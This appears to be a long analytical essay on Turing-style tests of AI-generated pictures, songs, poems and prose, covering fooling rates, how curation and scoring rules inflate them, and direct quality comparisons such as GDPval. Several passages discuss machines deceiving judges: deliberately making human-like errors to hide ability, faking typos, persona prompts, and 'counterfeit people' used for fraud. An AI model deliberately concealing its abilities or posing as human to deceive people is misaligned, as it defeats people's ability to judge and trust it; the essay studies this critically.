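Before these tests, Gajewska had the students rate four other pictures from 1 ("I do not like this image at all") to 5 ("I like this image very much"). The philosopher Margaret Boden had suggested in 2010 that an artistic program could pass a Turing test by producing work that was indistinguishable from a human artist's, that people valued as highly, or both.

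The two AI pictures averaged 3.3 and the two human ones 3.2, but the difference was not significant. Gajewska concludes that people think as highly of AI art as of human art. The paper's discussion section gives the averages as 3.4 and 3.3, and averaging the scores of the individual pictures gives a wider gap, about 3.5 to 3.1.

The averages also don't show that people clearly preferred the AI picture in one pair and the human picture in another. An AI picture called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* scored 3.9, significantly more than the 2.7 for a seventeenth-century painting of an archduchess's salon by Willem van Haecht. In the other pair, a picture by Winkelmann scored 3.4, significantly more than the 3.0 for DALL-E 2's party of dinosaurs. With so few works, the result depends almost entirely on which ones the researcher chose. The scores also measure liking, which is only part of aesthetic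 value.

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analyses a much larger dataset, from a public online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human work and named a favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. People were more likely to think a picture was human work if it was their favourite, and this was true of all 50 pictures, whether made by AI or by people.

People with the most negative opinions of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent of those with the most positive opinions. The critics were more likely to believe that a human had made their AI favourite. In every group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI favourite and believed a human had made it.

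The data can't show whether people thought a person had made a picture because they liked it, or liked it because they thought a person had made it. Chen found the same pattern in a poetry experiment where 230 people rated each poem before judging who had written it. That order makes it a little more likely that the liking came first, though readers may have silently guessed the author while rating. Either way, the fooling rate in a test of pictures or poems partly reflects how much people enjoyed them.

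### How selection moves the fooling rate

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a curator can change the result. On a public website, 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments of whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 AI images, made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

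Visitors to a website about spotting fakes correctly identified 76 percent of the AI images and 74 percent of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. They did clearly better than chance, and about as well as online judges did at recognising ELIZA in conversation. The images came from 2024 generators, and these visitors may be more observant than most people, so current generators would probably fool an ordinary audience more often.

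People recognised 72 percent of the AI images when they had one second to look, and 82 percent when they had 20 seconds. Some faults, such as a hand with too many fingers, are visible at a glance, while others, such as slack strings on a tennis racket, need a closer look. AI portraits were harder to spot than full-length figures, probably because a single face against a blurred background leaves fewer places for mistakes.

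But two of the researchers' choices made the generators look better. They selected the 450 images from more than 3,000, looking for those that were not obviously artificial. They also left out of their accuracy figures the images that more than 90 percent of people got right (68 AI-generated and 4 real).

To find out how much the first selection mattered, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the chosen images and ran the same prompts again at least 11 times each, this time keeping everything. One example comes from Stable Diffusion:

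| Image from the same prompt | Recognised as AI | Fooling rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The researchers' original choice | 37% | 63% |
| Most convincing of 12 new images | 42% | 58% |
| Middle of the 12 | 59% | 41% |
| Least convincing of the 12 | 83% | 17% |

The same generator, given the same prompt, can pass or fail depending on which image the organisers show. With a pass mark of 50 percent, it passes only if they show one of the top two images. With a pass mark of 30 percent, it fails only if they show the worst one.

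Across all 39 prompts, the original choices were harder to recognise than 84 percent of the new images. The effect was largest for the originals that had fooled people most. When only 30 to 50 percent of people had recognised the original, they recognised the new versions 31 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gap is expected, because an image that does exceptionally well is partly lucky, and a new attempt will usually be closer to average. But when a curator can see that an image came out well and keep it, that luck is part of the benefit of selection.

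A program's result also depends on how many pictures the curator can choose from. If the fooling rates of its pictures follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the program's mean rate is 40 percent and the standard deviation is 12 points, a curator who can recognise the best picture could show one with a rate of about 60 percent.

Selection has the same effect on poems. Gajewska describes a 2021 experiment by Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink in which GPT-2, an early language model, continued poems from their opening lines. Readers could not reliably tell its poems from human ones when people had picked its best attempts. The researchers tested randomly chosen poems separately, because the best attempts show what the model and a human editor can do together.

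In most tests, someone selects the works that the judges see. OpenAI had already chosen DALL-E 2's pictures for publicity before Gajewska chose among them, and the researchers who tested machine-written art criticism replaced critiques that had obvious errors. Selection can be reasonable when a test is meant to measure the threat of deception, because someone who uses an image generator to deceive people will also throw away the failures. But a test of the best images is a poor guide to what the program will produce on any one attempt. Organisers should say how many works the program made and how they picked the ones they showed.

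### Songs

In November 2025 the streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97 percent of people could not tell AI music from human music. In October the polling firm Ipsos had surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer, playing them three tracks and asking whether each was fully AI-generated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, two by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

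The announcement states that 97 percent "failed" but does not define failing. If it means getting any of the three tracks wrong, someone tossing a coin would fail 87.5 percent of the time, and someone who was right about two of the three would also fail. If all 97 percent had got two right, listeners would have been right about 68 percent of the tracks on average, which is a fairly good score. If they had got all three wrong, the average would have been 3 percent. The published figure fits either case, so nobody can calculate a fooling rate from it.

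Even full results would have covered only three tracks. Deezer also has an interest in the answer, because the same announcement promotes its own system for detecting and labelling AI music. The survey is better evidence of people's opinions than of their ability to recognise AI music. For example, 80 percent of respondents want AI songs to be clearly labelled.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test. The researchers collected songs that people had made with the generator Suno and shared on Reddit, and paired them with songs by independent artists from a collection assembled in 2019, before such generators were on the market. Neither set of songs was famous. The researchers had not made the AI songs themselves, but the people who shared them had presumably picked songs they were pleased with.

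Each listener heard four pairs of songs, two random and two very similar, and spent about three minutes on each pair. The form offered five answers: the first song was AI-generated, the second was, neither was, both were, or the listener could not say. A final pair, the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song described in its first line as not a human song, checked whether listeners were paying attention. Of the 653 people who started, Figueiredo and colleagues kept the 308 who knew the Beethoven, got that pair right and had not heard any of the earlier songs. Most were Portuguese speakers, and 100 of the participants were paid online workers.

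Listeners named a single song as AI-generated in 57 percent of their answers. When they did, they were right 60 percent of the time overall, 53 percent with random pairs and 66 percent with similar ones. The result for random pairs was not significantly different from chance and would probably pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, but the result for similar pairs would not.

The other 43 percent of answers were always wrong, because every pair contained exactly one AI song. How they count changes the fooling rate a great deal:

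| Treatment of "both", "neither" and "cannot say" | Listeners right | Fooling rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 60% | 40% |
| Replace them with coin tosses | 56% | 44% |
| Count them as failures to identify the AI song | 34% | 66% |

The last row follows the rule that Warwick and Shah applied to undecided judges in 2014. Under that rule, Suno would pass comfortably even though listeners did better than chance. The coin-toss version is closest to an ordinary two-answer test, though listeners forced to choose might do better than chance.

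People did better when the songs were alike. A heavy metal song and a gentle pop song differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with who made them, and these differences distract the listener. Two similar electronic tracks have fewer such differences. Because the study assigned pairs to listeners at random, Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity itself caused the improvement.

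That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the random pairs drew on only five AI songs and the similar pairs on ten different ones, which may have been easier to recognise as AI. When the researchers accounted for some pairs being harder than others, the effect of similarity had a p-value of 0.0999, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A test that paired the same AI songs with both similar and dissimilar human songs would show whether similarity itself has an effect.

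People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music also did better, while older listeners did worse. In their comments, people most often mentioned the singing and the lyrics, and those who concentrated on vocal or technical features were more likely to be right. Accuracy rose to 75 percent for similar pairs that had lyrics.

Listeners may miss real differences between machine-made and human music. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) examined 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators, without human judges, and found recurring signs of machine production. Some generators left regular patterns in the sound's frequencies because of how the software builds a high-quality recording from a coarser one. Others used chord sequences that do not fit the style, or wrote parts that are physically impossible to play on the instrument. A guitarist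 might notice an impossible passage at once, but the frequency patterns are easier to find with software than by ear.

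## Whether the tests measure deception or quality

A listener can take a generated song for a person's work and still find it dull. A Turing-type test records only whether the listener was wrong about who made the song, yet organisers often treat the result as a measure of quality. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, call the usual versions of the test "highly gameable" and arguably an exercise in deception. They had in mind the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which relied largely on evasions and stock one-liners.

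Their complaint combines several arguments, some much better than others. All of them depend on the assumption that a machine can pass with poor work or fail with good work, and that assumption is easy to check.

### Good answers that fail and poor ones that pass

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as threatening a stranger with a gun to get money for drugs, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates.

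The readers first compared the passages for quality, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked the readers to identify it. The readers did significantly better than chance, although the researchers had predicted that they would not.

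GPT-4 therefore failed the identification test even though the same readers preferred its answers. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that its answers may have given it away by seeming too good. The answers were also about 25 percent longer than the students', which is a simpler explanation. Untrained readers' preferences are at least a judgement of the answers themselves, though they don't prove that the moral reasoning was sound.

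The table sets this case beside three from earlier tests. "Passed" means that judges did no better than chance at picking out the machine.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | CaBot's diagnoses, which physicians rated above the experts' and usually took for human work | GPT-4's moral explanations, which readers preferred to the students' |
| Poor work | The version of PARRY that replied at random, whose bizarre answers psychiatrists noticed but took for a patient's | ELIZA, which mostly turned judges' own words back into questions |

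A fooling rate would be an easy and reliable substitute for a quality rating if every case were like CaBot or ELIZA, but the other two cases show that it can mislead in both directions. Four hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens, but Zhang and colleagues found that imitation had little to do with conventional performance, which suggests that misleading fooling rates aren't rare.

### A forgotten carry

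In a live test the machine tries to make the judge falsely believe it is human, so hiding what it does well can help it pass. The wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue, 34957 + 70764 = 105621, which is 100 too low, may be an example.

The mistake is a very human one. The units add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The tens make 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The hundreds should make 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, but someone who forgets the carried 1 gets 16 and writes 6 instead of 7. The remaining columns come out right, and the answer is 105621.

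Turing does not say whether the witness is the machine, and the error may be an accident. But the error fits his prediction that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He added that a faulty machine would probably expose itself by choosing an unsuitable kind of mistake. An answer of 405721 would look strange in a way that a forgotten carry would not. The witness's 30-second pause also fits, since people are slow at long sums.

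Hayes and Ford thought this made the test a bad goal for engineers. To win, a machine has to conceal any "inhuman talents", so its builders end up with "an artificial con artist". They compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They pointed out that most useful programs are valuable because they do things people can't. Grosz objected that language in the game has no purpose except to succeed in the game. Outside the game, someone who asks for a sum usually wants the answer.

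This is a good argument against using the test to find useful machines, but a weaker argument that a passing machine lacks ability. To forget a carry on purpose, a machine has to know how to do the sum and how people get sums wrong. Turing's witness also finds checkmate in a chess problem after 15 seconds. But a judge who sees only the wrong sum can't tell a machine that is pretending from one that can't add, and both get the same credit for seeming human.

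The argument also applies mainly to systems told to pose as a person. Aharoni and colleagues used GPT-4 with its default settings and gave it no such instruction. When a reader mistakes a passage like that for a student's, no concealment is involved. The charge of concealment is therefore much stronger against live tests with a persona prompt than against most tests of finished work.

### Typing errors and wobbly lines

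Another argument is that judges decide by surface signs that have little to do with the quality of an answer. An early winner of the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. Hayes and Ford thought this clever but did not want such tricks to become central to their field.

Drawing programs can also imitate human imperfections, as chatbots do with typing errors. Pease and Colton's *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* discusses AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen that used random numbers to make its lines slightly uneven, as if drawn by hand. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "Artificial Wiggliness" and suspected that it was a major reason why people credited AARON with artistic insight. But a program can add uneven lines to any picture, even a badly composed one.

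Jones and Bergen concede part of this point in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an earlier version of their three-party study. Their judges paid a lot of attention to style, and the models passed only with a persona. But Jones and Bergen argue that, although a model can fail for superficial reasons, it can't pass on superficial tricks alone, because in every round of a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person.

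That reply works only if the real person shows the same surface signs. Suppose judges look only at whether a witness types casually. The machine always does, but its human rivals do 40 percent of the time. The machine then wins every round against a careful typist and half of the other rounds, for a win rate of 80 percent.

Real judges consider more than this, but some consider little more, like those in the Finnish test who trusted colloquial language and were nearly always wrong. Being chosen as the human over a real person is harder than fooling a judge who has nobody to compare with, but the judge may still have compared nothing important.

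Organisers could measure how much spelling, punctuation and length influence judges by showing them the same answers twice, once as written and once after an editor has standardised those features. Golub and colleagues standardised the style of their exam problems but did not test the original wording, so it is unclear how much the rewriting contributed to the students' poor results.

### Too much Shakespeare

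The verdict also depends on what judges expect of a machine. At the first Loebner contest, in Boston in November 1991, a woman named Cynthia Clay answered questions about Shakespeare, and three of the ten judges took her for a computer. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that at least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

The judge's reasoning that ignorance suggests a human was poor in 1991, when the programs in the contest knew almost nothing. It would be better now because programs know much more, and in Jones and Bergen's study ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human.

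Hayes and Ford give older examples. Pascal's calculating machine astonished European scholars because few people could do arithmetic, and quick mental calculation still counted as evidence of intellectual talent during the Second World War. Some people found ELIZA's conversation quite human when it was new, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges rejected programs at the first sign that they resembled it.

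A fooling rate therefore goes out of date. The same transcript might pass in 1966 and fail in 1991. Ideas of quality change too, and a phrase that chatbots have overused does become tiresome. But a reader can dislike that phrase whoever wrote it, while the judge in a Turing test marks it down only as a sign that a machine wrote it.

Jones and Bergen see some value in a test that changes with its judges. They quote Brian Christian, who took part in a contest as a human witness and thought the year after a machine first passed would be the most worth watching, because people would have to learn how to win again. That is a good reason to repeat the test, but changing judges also make it hard to compare this year's program with last year's unless the same judges meet both.

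A related worry is that people see minds almost everywhere. Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* reports on a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, where the speakers largely agreed that the test was close to meaningless. The computer scientist Alan Kay compared our reaction to watching a marionette, whose gestures move us although we know it is made of wood.

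Judges' readiness to see minds is mainly a problem for two-party tests. In a three-party test it helps both witnesses, so it can't by itself explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

### The program that specialised in whimsy

The same Boston contest is the best-documented case of builders learning to beat the test rather than to hold a conversation. The organisers knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they gave each witness a single topic and told judges not to use "trickery or guile". Equipment failures left two human witnesses and six programs, and each judge had about seven minutes with each witness.

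Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges took it for human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". It picked out keywords, made loosely related remarks and repeated judges' sentences with the pronouns changed. When one judge wrote "I can't say I understand the question" and added a thought about the whimsy of poets, the program asked how the judge knew this and repeated the whole message.

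Shieber, who refereed the contest, admired Weintraub's choice of whimsical conversation as a topic, because it allowed the program to talk nonsense that would have counted as failure on a topic like burgundy. He later asked Weintraub how he would show that his own program was a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both.

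Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", because PARRY's paranoia had excused the same faults. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had mocked the idea in 1974 by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which he noted would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

The rules may have inflated the programs' scores slightly. Only two witnesses were human, and judges knew that at least two were, so a judge who took one of the humans for a computer had to call at least one program human. The organiser, Robert Epstein, said this could have forced a mistake in two of the eight cases in which a judge took a program for human.

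Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, describes the later contests from a builder's point of view and calls his own two entries "glorious hacks". His most telling example is a program by Thomas Whalen, who built systems that answer questions on a particular topic. For the contest, Whalen gave his system the character of a barely literate night cleaner in trouble with his boss over a radio. It handled questions about the cleaner well and everything else badly. Whalen won in 1994, when the contest still restricted the topics, but usually finished behind Weintraub. He blamed this on his refusal to use non sequiturs. If he was right, judges preferred a program that changed the subject to one that tried to answer.

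Shieber thought such a contest would also hold back research. He imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. A clever entrant wins the first round with springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent a wing in a year, so everyone returns the next year with bigger springs. After 25 years the organisers report little progress in flight, although scientists elsewhere have been studying anatomy and the flight of birds.

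Events have largely supported him. The models that eventually passed came from general research on language, not from three decades of chatbot contests. This also weakens the argument today, because the developers of GPT-4.5 did not build it to win an imitation game, and only the prompt was a trick in Weintraub's sense.

Tests can encourage shortcuts even when they don't reward deception. Shieber saw this at the Message Understanding Conferences, an annual series of language-processing tests, where entrants turned over the years from sophisticated methods to spotting keywords and matching templates. Those shortcuts still had to produce the right answer, whereas Weintraub's only had to mislead the judge.

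### Pastiche

Creative work raises a further difficulty, because people usually expect it to be original. Pease and Colton, who work on computational creativity, think imitation is nearly the opposite of their field's aim, which is to build programs that produce new and valuable ideas. For example, a photo filter can make a snapshot look remarkably Impressionist without any innovation. The filter could do very well in a Turing-type test if the judges know only that Impressionists used visible brushstrokes.

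The reverse problem is at least as awkward, because a program with a distinctive style would fail every identification test, however good its pictures were. Most people can recognise a child's drawing, and a biologist could probably tell a lawn decorated by a bowerbird from one decorated by a person, but Pease and Colton point out that nobody thinks the child or the bird less creative for being identifiable.

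Boden (2010), in *The Turing test and artistic creativity*, took a more favourable view, arguing that computer art had already passed the test, occasionally at a world-class level. Boden's examples include AARON and David Cope's music program Emmy. But Boden also allowed a program to pass solely for the value of its work, even if people could tell that work from human art. One of Boden's cases was a computer artwork of changing coloured stripes that a gallery had shown alongside work by Rothko.

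Pease and Colton object that Boden's rule measures cultural impact and has little to do with Turing's game. They are right that it shouldn't be called a Turing test. The rule has the advantage that an original machine could pass it on merit, but the judges would then be assessing the art, and whether they could identify the artist would no longer matter.

The pastiche argument can also be overstated. Pease and Colton report Garnham's reply to Boden that the composers of the great symphonies had not invented the symphony. Much good work explores a form that already exists. In experiments by Pearce and Wiggins, listeners could pick out machine compositions that were too strange or too predictable, so a program needed some originality to pass, but not too much.

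The Turing test seems reasonable for a program that writes detective stories or chorales in the style of Bach. If the judges know the form well, a passing score is some evidence that the program has learned it. The test doesn't help evaluate a program meant to produce something new, because judges may take novelty as a sign that a machine made the work.

### When readers think they know who wrote it

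Organisers could try to avoid these problems by asking judges about quality as well as authorship, but the two answers can affect each other. For *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected responses from people and GPT-3.5 models to 60 scenarios. Some were trivial, such as whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer, and others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five.

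Another 230 people then read about 45 responses each. They said whether a person or an AI had written each one and whether they agreed with it. They earned five cents for every correct identification, and their average bonus of $1.46 implies that they were right about 64 percent of the time.

These readers preferred the models' justifications in dilemmas like the one on the bridge, and people's in the trivial cases. But in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written. The bias remained when the researchers shortened the models' responses and added typing errors. Readers were wrong about the source more than a third of the time, so some must have approved of a machine's answer while thinking it was a person's.

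The belief may not have lowered the agreement. Garcia and colleagues did not assign the beliefs, so readers may have disliked an answer first and then decided a machine wrote it. Chen's picture data, in which people tended to think their favourite was human work, are ambiguous in the same way.

Researchers can settle the matter by labelling the work themselves. In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, telling readers that a poem was written by a human or a machine changed how they rated it, so the label itself affects ratings. The label may work by raising the ratings of human work. Garcia and colleagues cite research on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, in which revealing the source narrowed the machine's lead over people without lowering the ratings of the machine's work. Those readers seem to have been influenced more by a preference for people than by a dislike of machines.

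Boden describes critics who admired a work and withdrew their praise when they learned that a program had made it. In *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, Colton, Cook and colleagues argue that researchers have made this bias worse by running Turing-style comparisons. That is plausible, because someone searching a painting for signs of a machine doesn't look at it as a gallery visitor would.

But it is not always prejudice to change your opinion of a work after learning who made it. Pease and Colton cite Askew on the poetry magazine *Anon*, whose reviewers don't know who wrote the poems. Askew would find one poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it, and insightful if a man had. Readers may similarly have good reason to care whether the author of a war memoir was ever in a war, but they have much less reason to care who wrote a correct diagnosis or assembly instructions.

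Aharoni and colleagues asked about quality first, which is a sensible precaution when work should be judged on its own merits. They then asked who the readers thought had written the passages, offering choices such as high school students or graduate students in philosophy, to find out whether anyone had guessed that a computer was involved before they mentioned one. If they had asked about the computer first, the readers' preference for GPT-4 might have shrunk or disappeared.

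### What a judge can learn by asking

Defenders of Turing's test have a good reply to much of this criticism: the judge can ask questions. Turing's imaginary examination of a poet continues past the well-known exchange about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether Mr Pickwick reminds the poet of Christmas, and the poet says that in a way he does. The examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day, so Mr Pickwick might not mind being compared to one. The poet replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

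It is hard to see how a program could keep up such answers with stock phrases. It would need to know about Dickens, the weather and what people find flattering, and to connect them when asked. Pretending to understand the line would then require much the same abilities as understanding it. Turing did not think Jefferson could dismiss answers that good as "an easy contrivance".

Pease and Colton reject Turing-type tests for creative programs but agree that questioning is the best part of the idea. They suggest that a judge could, for example, ask a human and a machine artist to "Draw something warm", to break a rule of Impressionism and paint in the resulting style, or to say who has influenced them. In 2011 they thought no existing system was close to passing such a test. A photo filter would still fail at the first request, but current image generators and language models can at least attempt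 all three.

The Loebner Prize provides some evidence that questioning helps. In 1995 the organisers lifted the restrictions, so judges could talk about anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than before. But the judges that year all worked in or around the computer industry, most of them as journalists, so their expertise may have mattered as much as the freer questioning.

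Judges also have to use that freedom, but in Jones and Bergen's study they mostly made small talk. The reply applies to a demanding test that Turing described but few organisers have tried to run.

Even with excellent questions, the judge's verdict is a poor measure of understanding because, as Feigenbaum saw, a machine can lose a round by answering too well. Organisers who want to measure understanding have to keep the answers and mark them separately from the verdict.

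Jones and Bergen accept a version of this when they call the test a measure of humanlikeness. They suggest that Turing may have thought intelligence was the main obstacle to seeming human, but that intelligence is no longer enough.

### Deception as the thing to measure

The ability to deceive is itself worth measuring. Jones and Bergen describe the test as measuring substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. They call systems that can do this "counterfeit people", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Such systems could help criminals manipulate people into giving up money or information. They could also weaken trust in genuine conversations, much as forged banknotes weaken trust in real ones.

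When the test is used to measure the risk of deception, most of the earlier objections become reasons to run it. A fraudster will also hide a model's strengths, copy people's typing errors and exploit whatever the victim believes about machines. A test without the persona prompt would underestimate the danger.

The usual five-minute game is only a rough guide to how well a machine could commit fraud. Its judges know that one witness is a machine, but most fraud victims have no such warning, which probably makes them easier to deceive. However, the judges lose nothing by being wrong, so they may be less suspicious than a victim whom a stranger asks for a bank transfer. A machine that seems human must also get the victim to trust it enough to pay. Jones and Bergen suggest rewarding judges to see whether they do better when more is at stake.

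Substitutability is a less convincing reason when it refers to jobs. Jones and Bergen think systems that pass could take over parts of jobs that involve short conversations. But the model that passed was playing a shy teenager who mostly answered in fewer than five words. An insurance company would not want that character to handle its claims, because customers might well believe it was a person but would probably still ask to speak to someone else.

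### Where a fooling rate is still useful

A fooling rate is a reasonable measure of whether people can recognise a machine, which matters for decisions about labelling as well as for fraud. If readers can't tell generated news reports from a journalist's, a newspaper that wants them to know the difference has to label the generated ones, whether or not they are any good.

The rate is also relevant to products that are supposed to resemble people, such as a dubbed voice or a simulated patient for trainee psychiatrists. Likeness is part of their quality but rarely all of it, since a simulated patient, for example, must also have the right symptoms.

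An expert test with searching questions can provide evidence of ability, especially if the human witness is as good as Feigenbaum wanted. A pass means more in such a test, because a machine can't get through an hour of astrophysics questions with evasions and small talk. A failure is still hard to interpret until someone reads the answers.

The objection that the test measures deception rather than quality is right when a fooling rate is used to grade stories, pictures or songs. If a story generator's fooling rate rises from 20 to 35 percent, its stories have become harder to recognise as machine-written. The increase may come from better plots, or from a few spelling mistakes and fewer unusual ideas. The developer will have to ask readers about the stories to find out which.

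## Criteria that ask about quality directly

The simplest way to test whether a story generator writes well is to show readers two stories, one by the generator and one by a person, and ask which is better. The readers don't know who wrote either story, and nobody asks them to guess. The score is the share of pairs in which they choose the generator's story.

A score of 50 percent means readers like the machine's stories as much as those written by people, and a higher score means they prefer the machine's.

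### Trained writers and lay readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the quality of machine and human prose. They paid 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

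The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They left out the passages the models would later have to imitate. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 lay readers with college degrees. Some comparisons asked which passage was better written. Others also showed the author's original and asked which passage was closer to its style. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's passage.

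| Machine and question | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models, closer in style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are derived from the paper's odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The trained writers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper treats as a preference of about eight to one for the human passages. But this ratio is the odds of choosing the machine's passage divided by the odds of choosing the person's. That equals the square of the odds of choosing the machine's passage, so the trained writers actually preferred the human passages by a little under three to one.

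When the models were only prompted, trained writers clearly thought the human passages were better written, while lay readers slightly preferred the machine's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, though the trained writers did so by a smaller margin.

Clichés explain part of the difference. An automatic detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly the detector rated a prompted passage as machine-written, the less the trained writers liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of this effect. Lay readers did not penalise such passages.

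Lay readers also agreed very little with one another about quality. Their level of agreement implies that two of them would choose the same passage from a pair only about 55 percent of the time, compared with roughly three quarters of the time for two trained writers. An average over many lay readers is still useful to a publisher, but one lay reader's choice is weak evidence about a particular passage. The study can't show whether the trained writers agreed more because they were better at recognising good prose or because similar programmes had taught them similar tastes.

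The result also doesn't show that a machine writes better than Atwood. The human passages were imitations, written to order for $75 each, and 450 words is too short to test a plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's passages, but the quiz also compared short passages.

Readers may favour writing that is easy to enjoy on a first reading. This probably helps explain why readers rated ChatGPT's simple rhymed poems above those of famous poets. A developer who trains a generator to win such comparisons may therefore get stories that are smoother but no more original.

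### Expert grading of professional work

A lay reader's taste matters for a novel but is a poor guide to whether a legal brief is sound. OpenAI therefore had people in the relevant occupation grade the work in GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Unlike the judge in Feigenbaum's expert test, these specialists do not have to identify the machine's work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

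The main results come from 220 of these tasks. A grader reads the request and reference files, then ranks unlabelled versions by a person and one or more models. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model beats or ties with the person.

Counting ties as successes inflates the model's score. If graders prefer the model's work in 30 cases out of 100 and the person's in 30, and call the other 40 ties, the two are evenly matched but the model scores 70 percent. The organisers at the Royal Society similarly counted undecided judges in Eugene Goostman's favour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows the share of outright wins by default and offers the share of wins and ties combined as an option.

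In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time, so graders preferred the professional's work in just over half of the comparisons. By April 2026, the table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave win-or-tie rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders therefore preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's only about 15 percent of the time.

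This kind of grading takes a lot of time. The researchers had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times and had three people grade every attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model in separate pairs would take a full-time grader about a year.

Expert graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time and costs far less. But it learned to grade like the experts, so it may also have learned their biases. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

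Presentation may also affect the grades. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did much better with formatted files than with plain text, and suggests that a neat layout can raise the grade even when the content is no better. But different occupations use different file types, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

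A change of prompt gives a better idea of how much presentation matters. Black squares had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, so the researchers told it to check its work, inspect each page as an image and avoid unusual characters. The squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from fewer factual errors rather than better presentation, and a client would reasonably object to black squares anyway.

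The researchers also could not make the grading completely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who dislikes machine work could have recognised some of it and marked it down.

The choice of tasks limits what a high score means. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with full instructions, whereas professionals often have to ask a real client what the job is. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to matter most. The best model scored 12 percent when the benchmark came out in November 2026 (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). GPT-5.5's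 84.9 percent is how often it won or tied against a professional, not the share of work it did correctly, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

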